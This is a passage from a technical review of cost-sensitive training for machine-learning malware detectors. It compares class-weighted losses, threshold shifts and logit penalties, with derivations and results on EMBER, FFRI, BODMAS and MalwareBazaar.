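| Malicious | −α(1 − p) | αp(1 − p) |
| Harmless | βp | βp(1 − p) |

The value of a leaf is minus the sum of its files' gradients, divided by the sum of their second derivatives. (LightGBM also shrinks this value and applies some corrections against overfitting.) Suppose every logit starts at zero, and 10 malicious and 40 harmless files land in the same leaf. With α = β = 1, the gradients sum to 15 and the second derivatives to 12.5, so the leaf's value is −1.2 and its files look harmless. Raising α to 5 changes the sums to −5 and 22.5, so the value becomes +0.22 and the same files look malicious.

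The factors α and β only matter in leaves that contain both classes. In a leaf with only malware, α multiplies both sums and cancels out. Only the ratio α/β matters, so doubling both factors has no effect except on corrections that have a fixed size.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed malware

Gao tried 39 values for each factor (1, 14, 27 and so on up to 495), for a total of 1,521 pairs. The tests used two collections of Windows programs. EMBER, which is public, has 600,000 labelled training files and 200,000 test files, with 2,351 features per file. Gao took another 375,000 training files and 100,000 test files, with 27 features per file, from the FFRI collection, which is not public. Malware makes up half of each test set, and Gao always used a decision threshold of 0.5.

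| Data | α | β | True positive rate | Missed malware | False alarms | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 1 | 1 | 97.17% | 2,833 | 1,392 | 0.979 |
| EMBER | 404 | 430 | 97.20% | 2,803 | 1,370 | 0.979 |
| EMBER | 430 | 339 | 97.30% | 2,702 | 1,462 | 0.979 |
| EMBER | 222 | 1 | 99.82% | 184 | 60,654 | 0.696 |
| EMBER | 1 | 248 | 92.96% | 7,042 | 333 | 0.963 |
| FFRI | 1 | 1 | 99.55% | 227 | 118 | 0.997 |
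| FFRI | 404 | 417 | 99.57% | 215 | 110 | 0.997 |
| FFRI | 469 | 287 | 99.64% | 181 | 129 | 0.997 |
| FFRI | 443 | 1 | 99.84% | 80 | 343 | 0.996 |
| FFRI | 1 | 417 | 99.04% | 479 | 34 | 0.995 |

The heaviest penalties on false alarms reduced them, as Gao intended, by about three quarters on EMBER and 71% on FFRI, but missed malware rose to between two and two and a half times its former level. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms and increases misses.

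Only the pairs 404/430 and 404/417 reduced both kinds of error, which changing a fixed model's threshold cannot do. However, the reductions are tiny, with 30 fewer misses and 22 fewer false alarms in 200,000 files on EMBER. Gao apparently picked these pairs as the best of 1,521 on the test set, so the reductions could be due to luck. Those on FFRI could also come from weaker protection against overfitting, because some of LightGBM's protections have a fixed size and multiplying the whole loss by about 400 leaves them with almost no effect.

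The figures in Gao's AUC column equal the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate at a threshold of 0.5. AUC normally means the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious file above a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on any threshold. *Gradient Boosting Decision Tree Ensemble Learning for Malware Binary Classification*, an earlier paper by Gao, Hasegawa and colleagues on the same FFRI collection, reported an AUC of 0.99994 for LightGBM at similar error rates. The drop to 0.696 on EMBER therefore means that 0.5 had become a very bad threshold for that model. It remains unknown whether the penalties made the ranking better or worse.

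Gao also proposes using two models together to decide which alarms analysts should look at first. Files that the strict model (α = 1, β = 248) flags have first priority. Files that only the balanced model (430/339) flags come second, and everything else comes last. If the balanced model also flags everything that the strict one does, as Gao's own subtraction assumes, the EMBER test files divide as follows:

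| Priority | Malicious files | Harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| First | 92,958 | 333 |
| Second | 4,340 | 1,129 |
| Third | 2,702 | 98,538 |

About one alarm in 280 is false in the first group, compared with one in five in the second. Sorting alarms like this is sensible, but it doesn't require two models, since one model with two thresholds also produces three groups.

### Was the test chronological?

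The EMBER test used files newer than the training files, though it covered only a short period. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), which introduced the data, put files that first appeared in November and December 2017 into the test set and older files into the training set. It is not entirely clear which edition Gao used, because the thesis names the 2018 edition but describes version 1 of the features, which Elastic, the data's host, released only for the 2017 files. The 2018 edition is also split by date, according to *EMBERSim* (2023).

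Still, the result provides little evidence about drift. Two months is a short time, and Gao does not report errors by month or compare them with errors on files from the training period. The files are also unusually clear cases. Anderson and Roth called a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it, and harmless only if none had, and they describe EMBER as relatively "easy" for that reason.

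Gao does not describe splitting the FFRI data by date. The earlier paper used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, without regard to date. LightGBM's most important feature in that paper was the timestamp in the file header. A detector that relies on timestamps can do well when the training and test files come from the same period, but files from later years will carry timestamps that were absent from its training data.

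### The same effect from a moved threshold

In the ideal case, separate penalties are equivalent to a different threshold. Suppose that many files look identical to the detector and that a share q of them is malicious. If the detector gives them all the probability p, their average loss is

−[P_FN q log p + P_FP (1 − q) log(1 − p)].

The derivative with respect to the logit is P_FP(1 − q)p − P_FN q(1 − p), which is zero when

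p/(1 − p) = (P_FN/P_FP) · q/(1 − q).

The penalties multiply the odds of malware by P_FN/P_FP, or equivalently add ln(P_FN/P_FP) to the logit. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector then flags a file when

q > P_FP/(P_FP + P_FN).

When the penalty for a miss is five times the penalty for a false alarm, the threshold on the true probability falls from 1/2 to 1/6, and the logit shifts by ln 5 ≈ 1.61. A later test on Windows malware also used this 5-to-1 ratio.

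| True probability of malware | Probability after 5-to-1 training |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 0.167 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 |

The values in the right-hand column are no longer true probabilities, so an operator who treats them as true probabilities will overestimate the danger. The operator can also easily count the penalties twice. Training with penalties of 5 to 1 and then lowering the threshold to 1/6 makes the detector flag every file whose true probability of being malware exceeds 1/26.

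Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the same threshold from the costs of the two errors. If a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, and correct decisions cost nothing, flagging a file is worthwhile when 5q is greater than 1 − q, which means q above 1/6. Elkan also proved that an algorithm with a fixed threshold of 0.5 gives the same result if you multiply the number of negative training examples, or their weight, by 1/5.

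Even so, Elkan recommended leaving the training data unchanged and applying the costs afterwards, to the estimated probabilities. He argued that rebalancing barely changes how standard methods grow a single decision tree. The advice is similar for boosting, which combines many trees. In *Cost-sensitive boosting algorithms*, Nikolaou, Edakunni and colleagues (2016) counted 15 cost-sensitive variants of AdaBoost, an older boosting method. They recommend the original algorithm with a shifted threshold for its simplicity, flexibility and performance, provided its probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 20% of the files with a score of 0.2 are malicious.

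With separate penalties, changing their ratio also means retraining the detector, whereas an operator with a calibrated classifier only has to move the threshold, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out. If the classifier's probabilities are unreliable but it ranks examples well, the developer can search for the best threshold on validation data, as *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) explains.

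Gao does not report how the unweighted model would have performed with a higher threshold, which is the main gap in the study. Anderson and Roth offer a rough comparison. Their LightGBM model, trained with ordinary cross-entropy, detected 93% of the malware with under 0.1% false alarms at a threshold of 0.871. Gao's strict model also detected 93%, but with 0.33% false alarms. If both used the 2017 files, raising the threshold clearly worked better than weighting the loss. But even Gao's unweighted model did worse than theirs, despite having more and larger trees. This suggests that Gao may have used the 2018 files, which Elastic says were selected to be harder to classify.

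### When training with penalties can do more

The equivalence holds only if the model can represent the true probability for every kind of file. A model that is too simple has to get some files wrong, and the penalties then influence which ones.

Suppose a detector can check only one of two features and is tested on 100 malicious and 100 harmless files. Feature A occurs in 80 of the malicious files and one of the harmless ones. Feature B occurs in 99 malicious and 30 harmless files. Training with ordinary cross-entropy selects A, so the detector misses 20 malicious files and raises one false alarm. If the penalty is 5 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the total penalty is 101.

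Lowering the threshold hardly helps. The detector separates files into only two groups, those with A and those without, and at a threshold of 1/6 it flags both. It catches all the malware but raises 100 false alarms, for a total penalty of 100. Training with 5-to-1 penalties makes the detector select B instead. It then misses one malicious file and raises 30 false alarms, for a total penalty of 35.

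Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) prove in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* that moving the threshold is optimal, given enough data, if the model family includes the true probabilities. Otherwise the best model depends on the cost ratio. In their main example, a classifier must use a straight line to separate two classes that form elliptical clouds with different orientations. The best line turns as the costs change, but moving the threshold only shifts the line without turning it. The best lines for the two most extreme cost ratios are perpendicular.

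Their experiments with linear models suggest that this matters only when there are enough data. On two data sets with 306 and 748 examples, none of the cost-sensitive methods did much better than a moved threshold. The gains were clearer on sets with 19,000 and 33,000 examples, but they came from a loss that approximates the actual cost of errors more closely than weighted cross-entropy does. On records of 1,000 German loan applicants, weighted training earned an average of 19.8 marks per applicant and a moved threshold earned 3.0. The standard errors were 15 and 18 marks, so the size of the gain is very uncertain, although a test on the paired results favoured weighting.

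Dmochowski and colleagues also warn that a model can overfit when a few examples carry most of the weight, because it in effect learns from a much smaller data set. They acknowledge an older experiment by Maloof in which changing the class balance of the training data gave practically the same results as moving the threshold.

Gao's EMBER model had 1,000 trees with up to 2,048 leaves each, so it was hardly too simple in this sense. The case for penalties is stronger for small models, such as a detector that must run quickly on a phone. In large neural networks, the effect of class weights can fade during training. The example with features A and B also shows a limitation under drift. The penalties favoured B because it occurs in nearly all the old malware, but it may not occur in next year's.

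### When the share of malware changes

There is one kind of drift for which a fixed ratio is exactly the right answer: a change in the share of malware alone, which shifts the correct logit of every file by the same amount. Elkan proved the corresponding formula for probabilities. If π is the share of malware in the training data and π′ the share in use, the correct ratio for equally costly errors is

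P_FN/P_FP = [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Suppose a company trains a detector on 1,000 malicious and 20,000 harmless files. It expects malware to become five times as common relative to harmless software, with 5,000 malicious files among the next 25,000. In both periods, 30% of the malware and 3% of the harmless files are packed and unsigned.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Probability of malware |
|---|---|---|---|
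| Training period | 300 | 600 | 0.33 |
| Later period | 1,500 | 600 | 0.71 |

A detector trained with ordinary cross-entropy gives these files a 0.33 probability of being malicious and flags none of them, so it misses 1,500 malicious files in the later period. With 5-to-1 penalties, the 300 malicious training files count as 1,500, which raises the predicted probability to 0.71, the same as in the later period. The detector then flags the whole group and makes 600 false alarms instead of 1,500 misses. Lowering the ordinary detector's threshold to 1/6 has the same effect, since 0.33 is above 1/6.

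The company has to know the factor in advance. If the share of malware does not change, the weighted detector raises 600 false alarms in this group to catch 300 malicious files, and makes twice as many errors as the ordinary one. If the company moved the threshold instead, it could wait until it had seen the new share.

Costs and class shares multiply. Ling and Sheng note that doubling the share of positives has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing one. If malware becomes five times as common relative to harmless files, and a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, the penalty for a miss should be 25 times the penalty for a false alarm.

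Gao's strictest EMBER setting, a penalty ratio of 1 to 248, looks extreme on a balanced test set but could be quite reasonable in use. Half of the training files are malware, far more than most companies would see. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the ratio is the correct adjustment for a stream with one malicious file for every 248 harmless ones. Applied to 1,000 malicious and 248,000 harmless files, Gao's error rates give 28 misses and 3,452 false alarms for the unweighted model, and 70 misses and 826 false alarms for the strict one. About half of the strict model's alarms would be genuine, compared with 22% for the unweighted model. However, a threshold of 248/249 on the unweighted model might do just as well.

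When malware changes, no fixed ratio of penalties is correct for every file. With 5-to-1 penalties, the packed file with a stolen signature, which had a logit of −4 in the toy detector, would rise only to about −2.4, and the detector would still miss it. Every harmless file with a logit between −1.61 and 0 would become a false alarm. The penalties can help catch malware whose logits have slipped just below the threshold, which is a realistic hope if malware drifts more than harmless software does. But the developer can't tell from the old data how far the logits will slip, and so has to guess the ratio.

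## Experiments in which class penalties fade during training

Separate penalties for the two classes, which machine-learning researchers call class weights, influence which mistakes a model makes on its training data. A large neural network can often avoid making any, because it can memorise every label. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) therefore asked whether class weights still affect such networks. They found a strong effect early in training that largely vanished when training went on long enough. In theory, a penalty on the logits should keep the effect from vanishing.

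### Cats, dogs and weights of 256 to 1

In their main experiment, Byrd and Lipton trained a network with five convolutional layers to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 collection. They compared 17 weightings. One treated the classes equally, and the others divided the loss on cats or on dogs by 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256. They trained nine networks for each weighting, from different random starting points, for 1,000 epochs (passes over the training data).

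During training, they tracked the share of test images that each network labelled "dog". They did this for cats and dogs, for the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, such as ships and frogs, and for 1,000 images of random noise. The last two groups show whether the decision boundary also differs far from the training data.

Early on, the share of "dog" labels followed the weights. By the end there was no clear relation between the two on any of the three groups, and every network without regularisation got 80% to 85% of the cats and dogs right. The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine networks, which are steadier than single networks, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

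A clear photograph of a cat should be labelled "cat" at any penalty ratio, so Byrd and Lipton repeated the test with 5% of the training labels in each class flipped. If the two animals are otherwise easy to tell apart, a photograph of a cat then has a 5% chance of carrying the label "dog", and the ideal classifier would label every image "dog" at any weight above 19 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights still made little difference, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. This matters for malware detection, where some files are ambiguous in the features that a detector reads.

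The effect of class weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of positive answers took over 100 epochs to stabilise. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so class weights can still have a large effect in ordinary use.

Weights also failed to correct for unequal class sizes, which is a common reason for using them. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cats or dogs from the training set, the networks labelled more test images as the larger class, and weights that exactly offset the imbalance did not fix this. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, ran a similar test with 4,000 cats and 400 dogs, and measured accuracy on 1,000 of each:

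| Training with cross-entropy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No class weights, trained to the end | 60.5% |
| Weights of 10 to 1, trained to the end | 57.8% |
| Weights of 10 to 1, stopped early | 62.5% |

Stopping the weighted network's training early gained nearly five points over training it to the end. But Wang and colleagues do not report results for an unweighted network stopped early, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the weights.

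### Early stopping, weight decay and batch normalisation

Class weights work early in training because they change the order in which a network learns. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but it only began to tell the rare ones apart around step 183. With class weights, it made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70.

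They explain this with a simplified model in which a network learns a distinction faster the more examples support it. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, learning to tell the rare ones apart takes about √R times as long. Suitable weights remove the delay, but in the simplified model training ends at the same solution with or without them.

A developer who relies on early stopping therefore controls the effect of the class weights partly through the number of epochs. A penalty ratio of 5 to 1 can have a large effect on the model after 10 epochs and almost none after 500.

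Byrd and Lipton also tried three common additions to training:

- **L2 regularisation**, another name for weight decay, restored some of the effect.
- **Dropout** did not.
- **Batch normalisation**, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard range, seemed to preserve some of the effect. A deeper network that used it still responded to the class weights after 1,000 epochs, but without it the effect faded as before.

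The L2 result fits Byrd and Lipton's explanation, since L2 keeps the network's weights from growing without limit and dropout does not. But it also means that the effect of the class weights depends on the strength of the L2 penalty, and they saw no principled way to choose that strength. They could not fully explain the result for batch normalisation. Networks with batch normalisation still produced large logits, so it had not simply stopped the logits from growing.

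In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated much of this work, training the same kind of network on cats and dogs for 500 epochs with seven weightings from 1:128 to 128:1 and three random starting points for each. At around epoch 230, the share of cat and dog test images that the networks classified as dogs converged to about 50%, the true share, for all seven weightings. The share classified as dogs converged to about 30% for images from the other eight classes and to nearly zero for random noise. L2 regularization again restored some of the weighting's effect, and dropout did not.

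However, L2 did not help when Vo trained on unequal numbers of cats and dogs. At ratios of up to 16 to 1, class weights that offset the imbalance made no difference with or without L2. Vo suspects that the varying size of the training sets played a part. But on a small artificial dataset with a 10-to-1 imbalance, class weights still improved a neural network after 10,000 epochs. Whether the effect of class weights fades therefore depends on the data and the training, and many epochs do not guarantee it.

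Vo also tried to test a change in the inputs, by training networks to tell animals from vehicles and changing the proportion of cats to dogs. Accuracy was about 50% with every method, no better than guessing, so the test can't show whether weights help against drift.

### Why long training cancels the weights

The explanation builds on Soudry and colleagues' result that gradient descent on separable data approaches the boundary with the widest margin. Wang and colleagues point out that multiplying an example's loss by five is the same as including the example five times. The widest-margin boundary depends only on where the nearest examples lie, so extra copies do not move it.

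A calculation with one feature shows how this happens. Suppose a detector computes z = wx + b and has two training files, a malicious one with x = 1 and a harmless one with x = −1. With equal penalties, the boundary lies halfway between them, at x = 0. With a penalty of 5 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, gradient descent from zero with a learning rate of 0.01 gives:

| Training steps | Logit of malicious file | Logit of harmless file | Boundary |
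|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | −0.8 | x = −0.47 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | −2.9 | x = −0.22 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | −5.3 | x = −0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.5 | −9.9 | x = −0.08 |

At first the detector flags many files that resemble the harmless file more than the malicious one. For a confident prediction, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks roughly as e^(−z), so an extra ln 5 ≈ 1.61 on the malicious file's logit offsets a fivefold weight. This difference stays constant while both logits keep growing in magnitude, so it becomes smaller relative to them, and the decision boundary slowly moves towards the midpoint between the two files.

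Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved this for linear models in general. After t steps, the distance between the direction of the weights and the widest-margin direction is at most a constant times

[log n + D(p*‖w) + M] / (γ* log t).

Here n is the number of examples, γ* is the widest possible margin, and M limits how large or small the class weights w can be. D(p*‖w) measures how far the class weights are from p*, which is nonzero only for the examples nearest the boundary. The class weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast training converges but not the solution it converges to. Because the denominator grows with the logarithm of t, halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. This slow rate is consistent with class weights still affecting a network long after it has classified every training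 example correctly.

The theorem is weaker for neural networks. Xu and colleagues show that, as the penalty on the network's weights shrinks to zero, the smallest margin approaches the same maximum whatever the class weights, but this does not quite prove that the boundaries are identical. The theorem also excludes networks with constant terms. Most real networks have them, so Byrd and Lipton's experiments remain the better evidence for those networks.

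Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the argument to methods that adjust the weights during training, such as group DRO. They also proved that, for very wide networks with L2 regularisation, the predictions stay close to those of unweighted training unless the regularisation is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

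Class weights keep their effect when the model cannot separate the training data. Xu and colleagues prove this for linear models, and Vo saw it in logistic regression on two interlocking crescents, which no straight line can separate. A common practical case is retraining only the last layer of a large network on new examples.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied that case and found that class weights do work, but that the usual choice is too small when data are scarce. Let d be the number of inputs to the last layer, n the number of examples and π the share of the rarer class. For squared loss and two round, bell-shaped clusters, the weight that equalises the error rates of the two classes is

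(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ), with δ = d/n.

When the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per input, this gives a weight of 7 instead of the usual 4. If δ exceeds 2π, no weight can equalise the error rates. In tests using cross-entropy on photographs of faces, larger weights also worked better when there were fewer examples.

### A logit penalty keeps the boundary off-centre

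Spectral decoupling stops the logits from growing, so the lead that the class weights give the malicious file does not become negligible. Neither Byrd and Lipton nor Vo tested a penalty on the logits, so what follows is a derivation rather than an experimental result.

Take the weighted loss with a penalty of 5 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, and add (λ/2)z² with λ = 0.1. The best logit for a malicious file solves

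5σ(−z) = 0.1z,

which gives z ≈ 2.82, a probability of 0.94. For a harmless file the weight is 1, so the best logit is about −1.63, as with equal penalties. The midpoint between the two is

(2.82 − 1.63)/2 ≈ +0.59.

In the one-feature detector, a file halfway between the two training files gets this logit, so the detector labels it malicious. Without the logit penalty, the file's logit also stays positive, at about 0.8, but the boundary keeps moving closer to the file. With the penalty, the boundary settles at x = −0.27 after roughly 1,000 steps.

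Different values of λ give different boundaries for the same 5-to-1 ratio:

| λ | Best logit, malicious | Best logit, harmless | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | approaches x = 0 |
| 0.01 | 4.67 | −3.36 | x = −0.16 |
| 0.1 | 2.82 | −1.63 | x = −0.27 |
| 1 | 1.18 | −0.40 | x = −0.49 |

Byrd and Lipton's complaint about L2 therefore applies here too. A developer cannot choose the penalty ratio and λ separately, because λ determines how far a given ratio moves the boundary. A very small λ also takes longer to have an effect. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) reports simulations in which a linear classifier with a weak logit penalty can first overfit much like an unpenalised one and improve only later. The delay grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero.

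The class weights must multiply only the cross-entropy term. If they multiply the whole loss, the equation for malware becomes 5σ(−z) = 5 · 0.1z. The fives cancel, both classes settle 1.63 from zero, and the boundary returns to the middle. A programmer could easily make this mistake by computing the penalised loss for each file and then applying the class weights.

Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for squared loss, which also has a finite optimum for each example. When a linear model can fit all the targets exactly, class weights do not change the solution it converges to. In an experiment on six images of handwritten digits, five of one digit and one of another, the weighted and unweighted models converged to the same solution. A finite optimum therefore preserves the effect of class weights only if the weights change that optimum.

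Multiplying the cross-entropy on malware by 5 has the same effect on the optimum for that class as dividing its λ by 5. Using a separate λ for each class, as in the 2021 experiment on hair colour, can therefore act much like class weights.

Wang and colleagues kept class weights effective without a logit penalty by using a loss that falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/z, instead of exponentially. Offsetting a fivefold weight then requires multiplying the logit by a constant rather than adding a constant to it, so the weight still has an effect however large the logits grow. In the one-feature detector with a 1/z loss, the malicious file's logit ends up 1.71 times as large as the harmless file's, and the boundary approaches x = −0.26. On the unbalanced cats and dogs, with the 10-to-1 weights raised to the power 3/2, this loss reached 63.0% accuracy after full training, compared with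 57.4% for cross-entropy with the same weights.

### The penalty alone does not move the threshold

The boundary in the one-feature detector lies between training files, where the model has to interpolate. A second derivation concerns a group of files that look identical to the detector, a share q of which is malicious. Suppose the model is flexible enough to give this group any logit without affecting other files. The logit penalty then adds one term, λz, to the derivative that gave the threshold of 1/6 for a 5-to-1 ratio:

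P_FP(1 − q)p − P_FN q(1 − p) + λz.

At z = 0, the last term vanishes and p is 1/2, which leaves [P_FP(1 − q) − P_FN q]/2. The loss has a single minimum, so the sign of this expression determines on which side of zero the best logit lies. Since λ does not appear in it, the detector flags the group when q exceeds P_FP/(P_FP + P_FN), the same condition as without the penalty. With a 5-to-1 ratio, the best logits are:

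| True share of malware | Logit without penalty | Logit with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.34 | −0.92 |
| 0.10 | −0.59 | −0.45 |
| 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.61 | 1.32 |
| 0.90 | 3.81 | 2.50 |

The logit penalty pulls every predicted probability towards 0.5 but moves none across it, so classifications at a decision threshold of 0.5 stay the same. They can change at any other threshold.

For a fully flexible model with a threshold of 0.5, λ cannot lower the FNR on kinds of files that are well represented in the training data. If adding the penalty changes how the model classifies later files, it must have learned different features or combined them differently.

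Beck and colleagues describe one such change for linear classifiers. With a logit penalty, training gathers all the logits of a class as tightly as possible around one value instead of maximizing the margin. They prove that for normally distributed data, this leads to Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that uses the averages and spread of all the examples. If the features are uncorrelated, each feature's weight is proportional to the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class.

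They also trained linear classifiers on the features that a fixed image network computes for CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy jumped when they added a logit penalty, then changed little as they strengthened it. They did not use class weights or test on data from a later period. Fisher's rule favours features that vary little within each class, so it would give a large weight to a trick that nearly all the old malware used, even if malware authors were about to abandon it.

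## A combined loss tested on Windows malware from 2017 to 2023

Maillet and Marais combined a logit penalty with separate penalties for false positives and false negatives in one loss function, Drift-Resilient Binary Cross-Entropy. They trained a detector on files collected up to 2018. On malware from 2020 to 2023, the new loss raised the detection rate from 36% to 49%, and adding two other changes raised it to 52%. Nearly all of the new loss's improvement came from the penalty on missed malware. The false positive rate (FPR) almost doubled on the only test set that contained harmless files.

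### The formula and its class weights

For a file with logit z and predicted probability p, the loss is

L = −[P_FN (N₁/N) y log p + P_FP (N₀/N) (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2)z².

N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of malicious and harmless training files, and N is their total. Maillet and Marais settled on P_FN = 5, P_FP = 1 and λ = 0.1. The class penalties multiply only the cross-entropy term, so the logit penalty does not cancel them.

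The factors N₁/N and N₀/N are odd because class weights are normally inversely proportional to class size, so that rare examples count for more. Here each example's weight is proportional to the size of its class, which favours the more common class. With 1,000 malicious and 20,000 harmless files, a malicious file would get a weight of 0.048 and a harmless one 0.952. Even if the loss penalised misses five times as heavily as false alarms, a malicious file would have only a quarter of the weight of a harmless one. On unbalanced data, it would probably be better to drop these factors or invert them.

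The two factors do little harm on EMBER, where the classes are about equal in size and both factors are close to one half. They halve the cross-entropy term but leave the logit penalty unchanged, so λ = 0.1 in this formula is as strong as λ = 0.2 in the usual one. The best logit for a single malicious file is then the solution of 2.5σ(−z) = 0.1z, which is 2.29 and corresponds to a probability of 0.91. For a harmless file, the best logit is −1.18, a probability of 0.24.

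If later changes in software move the logits, a typical malicious file's logit has to fall by 2.29 before the detector misses the file, while a harmless file's logit has to rise by only 1.18 to cause a false alarm. With equal penalties, both distances would be 1.18. The 5-to-1 ratio could therefore help against drift if malware changes more than harmless software does.

### Training on EMBER, testing on BODMAS and MalwareBazaar

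The detector is a residual network, a neural network in which some connections skip over layers. Maillet and Marais trained it on EMBER and tested it on two newer collections:

| Data | Period | Malicious files | Harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER (training) | up to 2018 | yes | yes |
| BODMAS (short-term test) | August 2019 to September 2020 | 57,293 | 77,142 |
| MalwareBazaar (long-term test) | 2020 to 2023 | yes | none |

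*BODMAS*, by Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, describes a collection drawn from the internal database of the security company Blue Hexagon. The collection uses the same 2,381 features as EMBER. The dates in the table apply only to the malware, because the harmless files go back to 2007. Many of the harmless files are therefore older than the training data, and the FPR on BODMAS may understate how often the detector would flag new harmless software.

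MalwareBazaar is a public website for sharing malware samples. Maillet and Marais did not add recent harmless files, which they say are hard to collect, partly for copyright reasons.

With ordinary settings for everything except the loss, they report these results at a threshold of 0.5:

| | Plain cross-entropy | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| BODMAS accuracy | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| BODMAS false negative rate (FNR) | 7.7% | 3.5% |
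| BODMAS FPR | 7.4% | 13.5% |
| MalwareBazaar accuracy | 36.4% | 48.8% |

The FPRs appear only in an appendix, but the other figures confirm them. Malware makes up 42.6% of BODMAS. Plain cross-entropy misclassified 7.53% of all files and missed 7.69% of the malware, so its FPR must be

(7.53% − 0.426 × 7.69%) / 0.574 = 7.4%.

On BODMAS, the combined loss reduced the number of missed malware files from about 4,400 to 2,000 but increased the number of benign files flagged as malware from about 5,700 to 10,400.

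### How much each part contributed

Maillet and Marais tried several values of λ and several pairs of penalties. Compared with equal penalties, they report, the 5-to-1 pair cost 2.9 points of accuracy on BODMAS and gained nearly 12 on MalwareBazaar. The logit penalty alone, at λ = 0.1, had added about 0.8 points on MalwareBazaar. Together, these figures imply roughly the following steps:

| Loss | BODMAS accuracy | MalwareBazaar accuracy |
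|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 92.5% | 36.4% |
| With logit penalty, λ = 0.1 | about 93.7% | about 37.2% |
| With 5-to-1 penalties as well | 90.8% | 48.8% |

The class penalties thus account for about 11.6 of the 12.4 points gained on MalwareBazaar. On BODMAS, the logit penalty apparently added a little over a point, but the class penalties lost more than that. At λ = 0.05, the logit penalty also helped mainly on BODMAS, the set closer in time to the training data, whereas a defence against long-term drift would ideally help more on the set further away in time.

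The logit penalty's gain of 0.8 points could easily be chance. The published tables contain no measure of variation between training runs, and just switching to a different validation set changed the accuracy of plain cross-entropy by 0.9 points on each test set. A real gain at a threshold of 0.5 would suggest that the network had learned to use the features differently, because in a fully flexible model the penalty moves no file across that threshold.

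With the other pairs, a heavier penalty on false alarms led to fewer false alarms and more misses. Maillet and Marais also considered a 3-to-1 ratio very good, but they preferred 5 to 1 because it had the highest accuracy on the most recent data.

### Newer validation files and fewer features

For the final model, Maillet and Marais also replaced a random validation set with the last 120,000 files in EMBER, so that the files used to monitor training were closer in time to those the detector would later classify. They used permutation importance to remove features, shuffling each feature's values across the files and dropping the feature if the F1 score hardly fell. Of the 2,381 features, 1,529 remained for plain cross-entropy and 1,478 for the combined loss.

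| Loss | Validation files | Features | BODMAS accuracy | BODMAS FNR | BODMAS FPR | MalwareBazaar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Random | All | 92.5% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 36.4% |
| Plain | Random | Fewer | 95.1% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 39.1% or 50.3% |
| Plain | Recent | All | 93.4% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 35.5% |
| Plain | Recent | Fewer | 95.6% | 4.1% | 4.6% | 36.8% |
| Combined | Random | All | 90.8% | 3.5% | 13.5% | 48.8% |
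| Combined | Random | Fewer | 92.6% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 49.2% or 50.3% |
| Combined | Recent | All | 91.3% | 1.9% | 13.8% | 49.7% |
| Combined | Recent | Fewer | 92.6% | 3.3% | 10.5% | 51.6% |

Maillet and Marais say that their final model detects 15.2% more malware than the baseline. That figure is in percentage points: detection rises from 36.4% to 51.6%, a relative gain of 42%. Compared with plain cross-entropy with the same two improvements, the gain is 14.8 points.

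On BODMAS, the improved version of plain cross-entropy missed less malware and raised fewer false alarms than the combined loss when both used random validation files and fewer features. With recent validation files, the combined loss missed 3.3% of malware, compared with 4.1% for cross-entropy, but it flagged more than twice as many harmless files.

Two cells in the table each contain two numbers because the paper's tables conflict. For plain cross-entropy with random validation files and fewer features, accuracy on MalwareBazaar is 39.1% in one table and 50.3% in the appendix. If 50.3% were right, removing features would have helped plain cross-entropy more than changing the loss did, and with fewer features the combined loss would have been slightly worse than plain cross-entropy.

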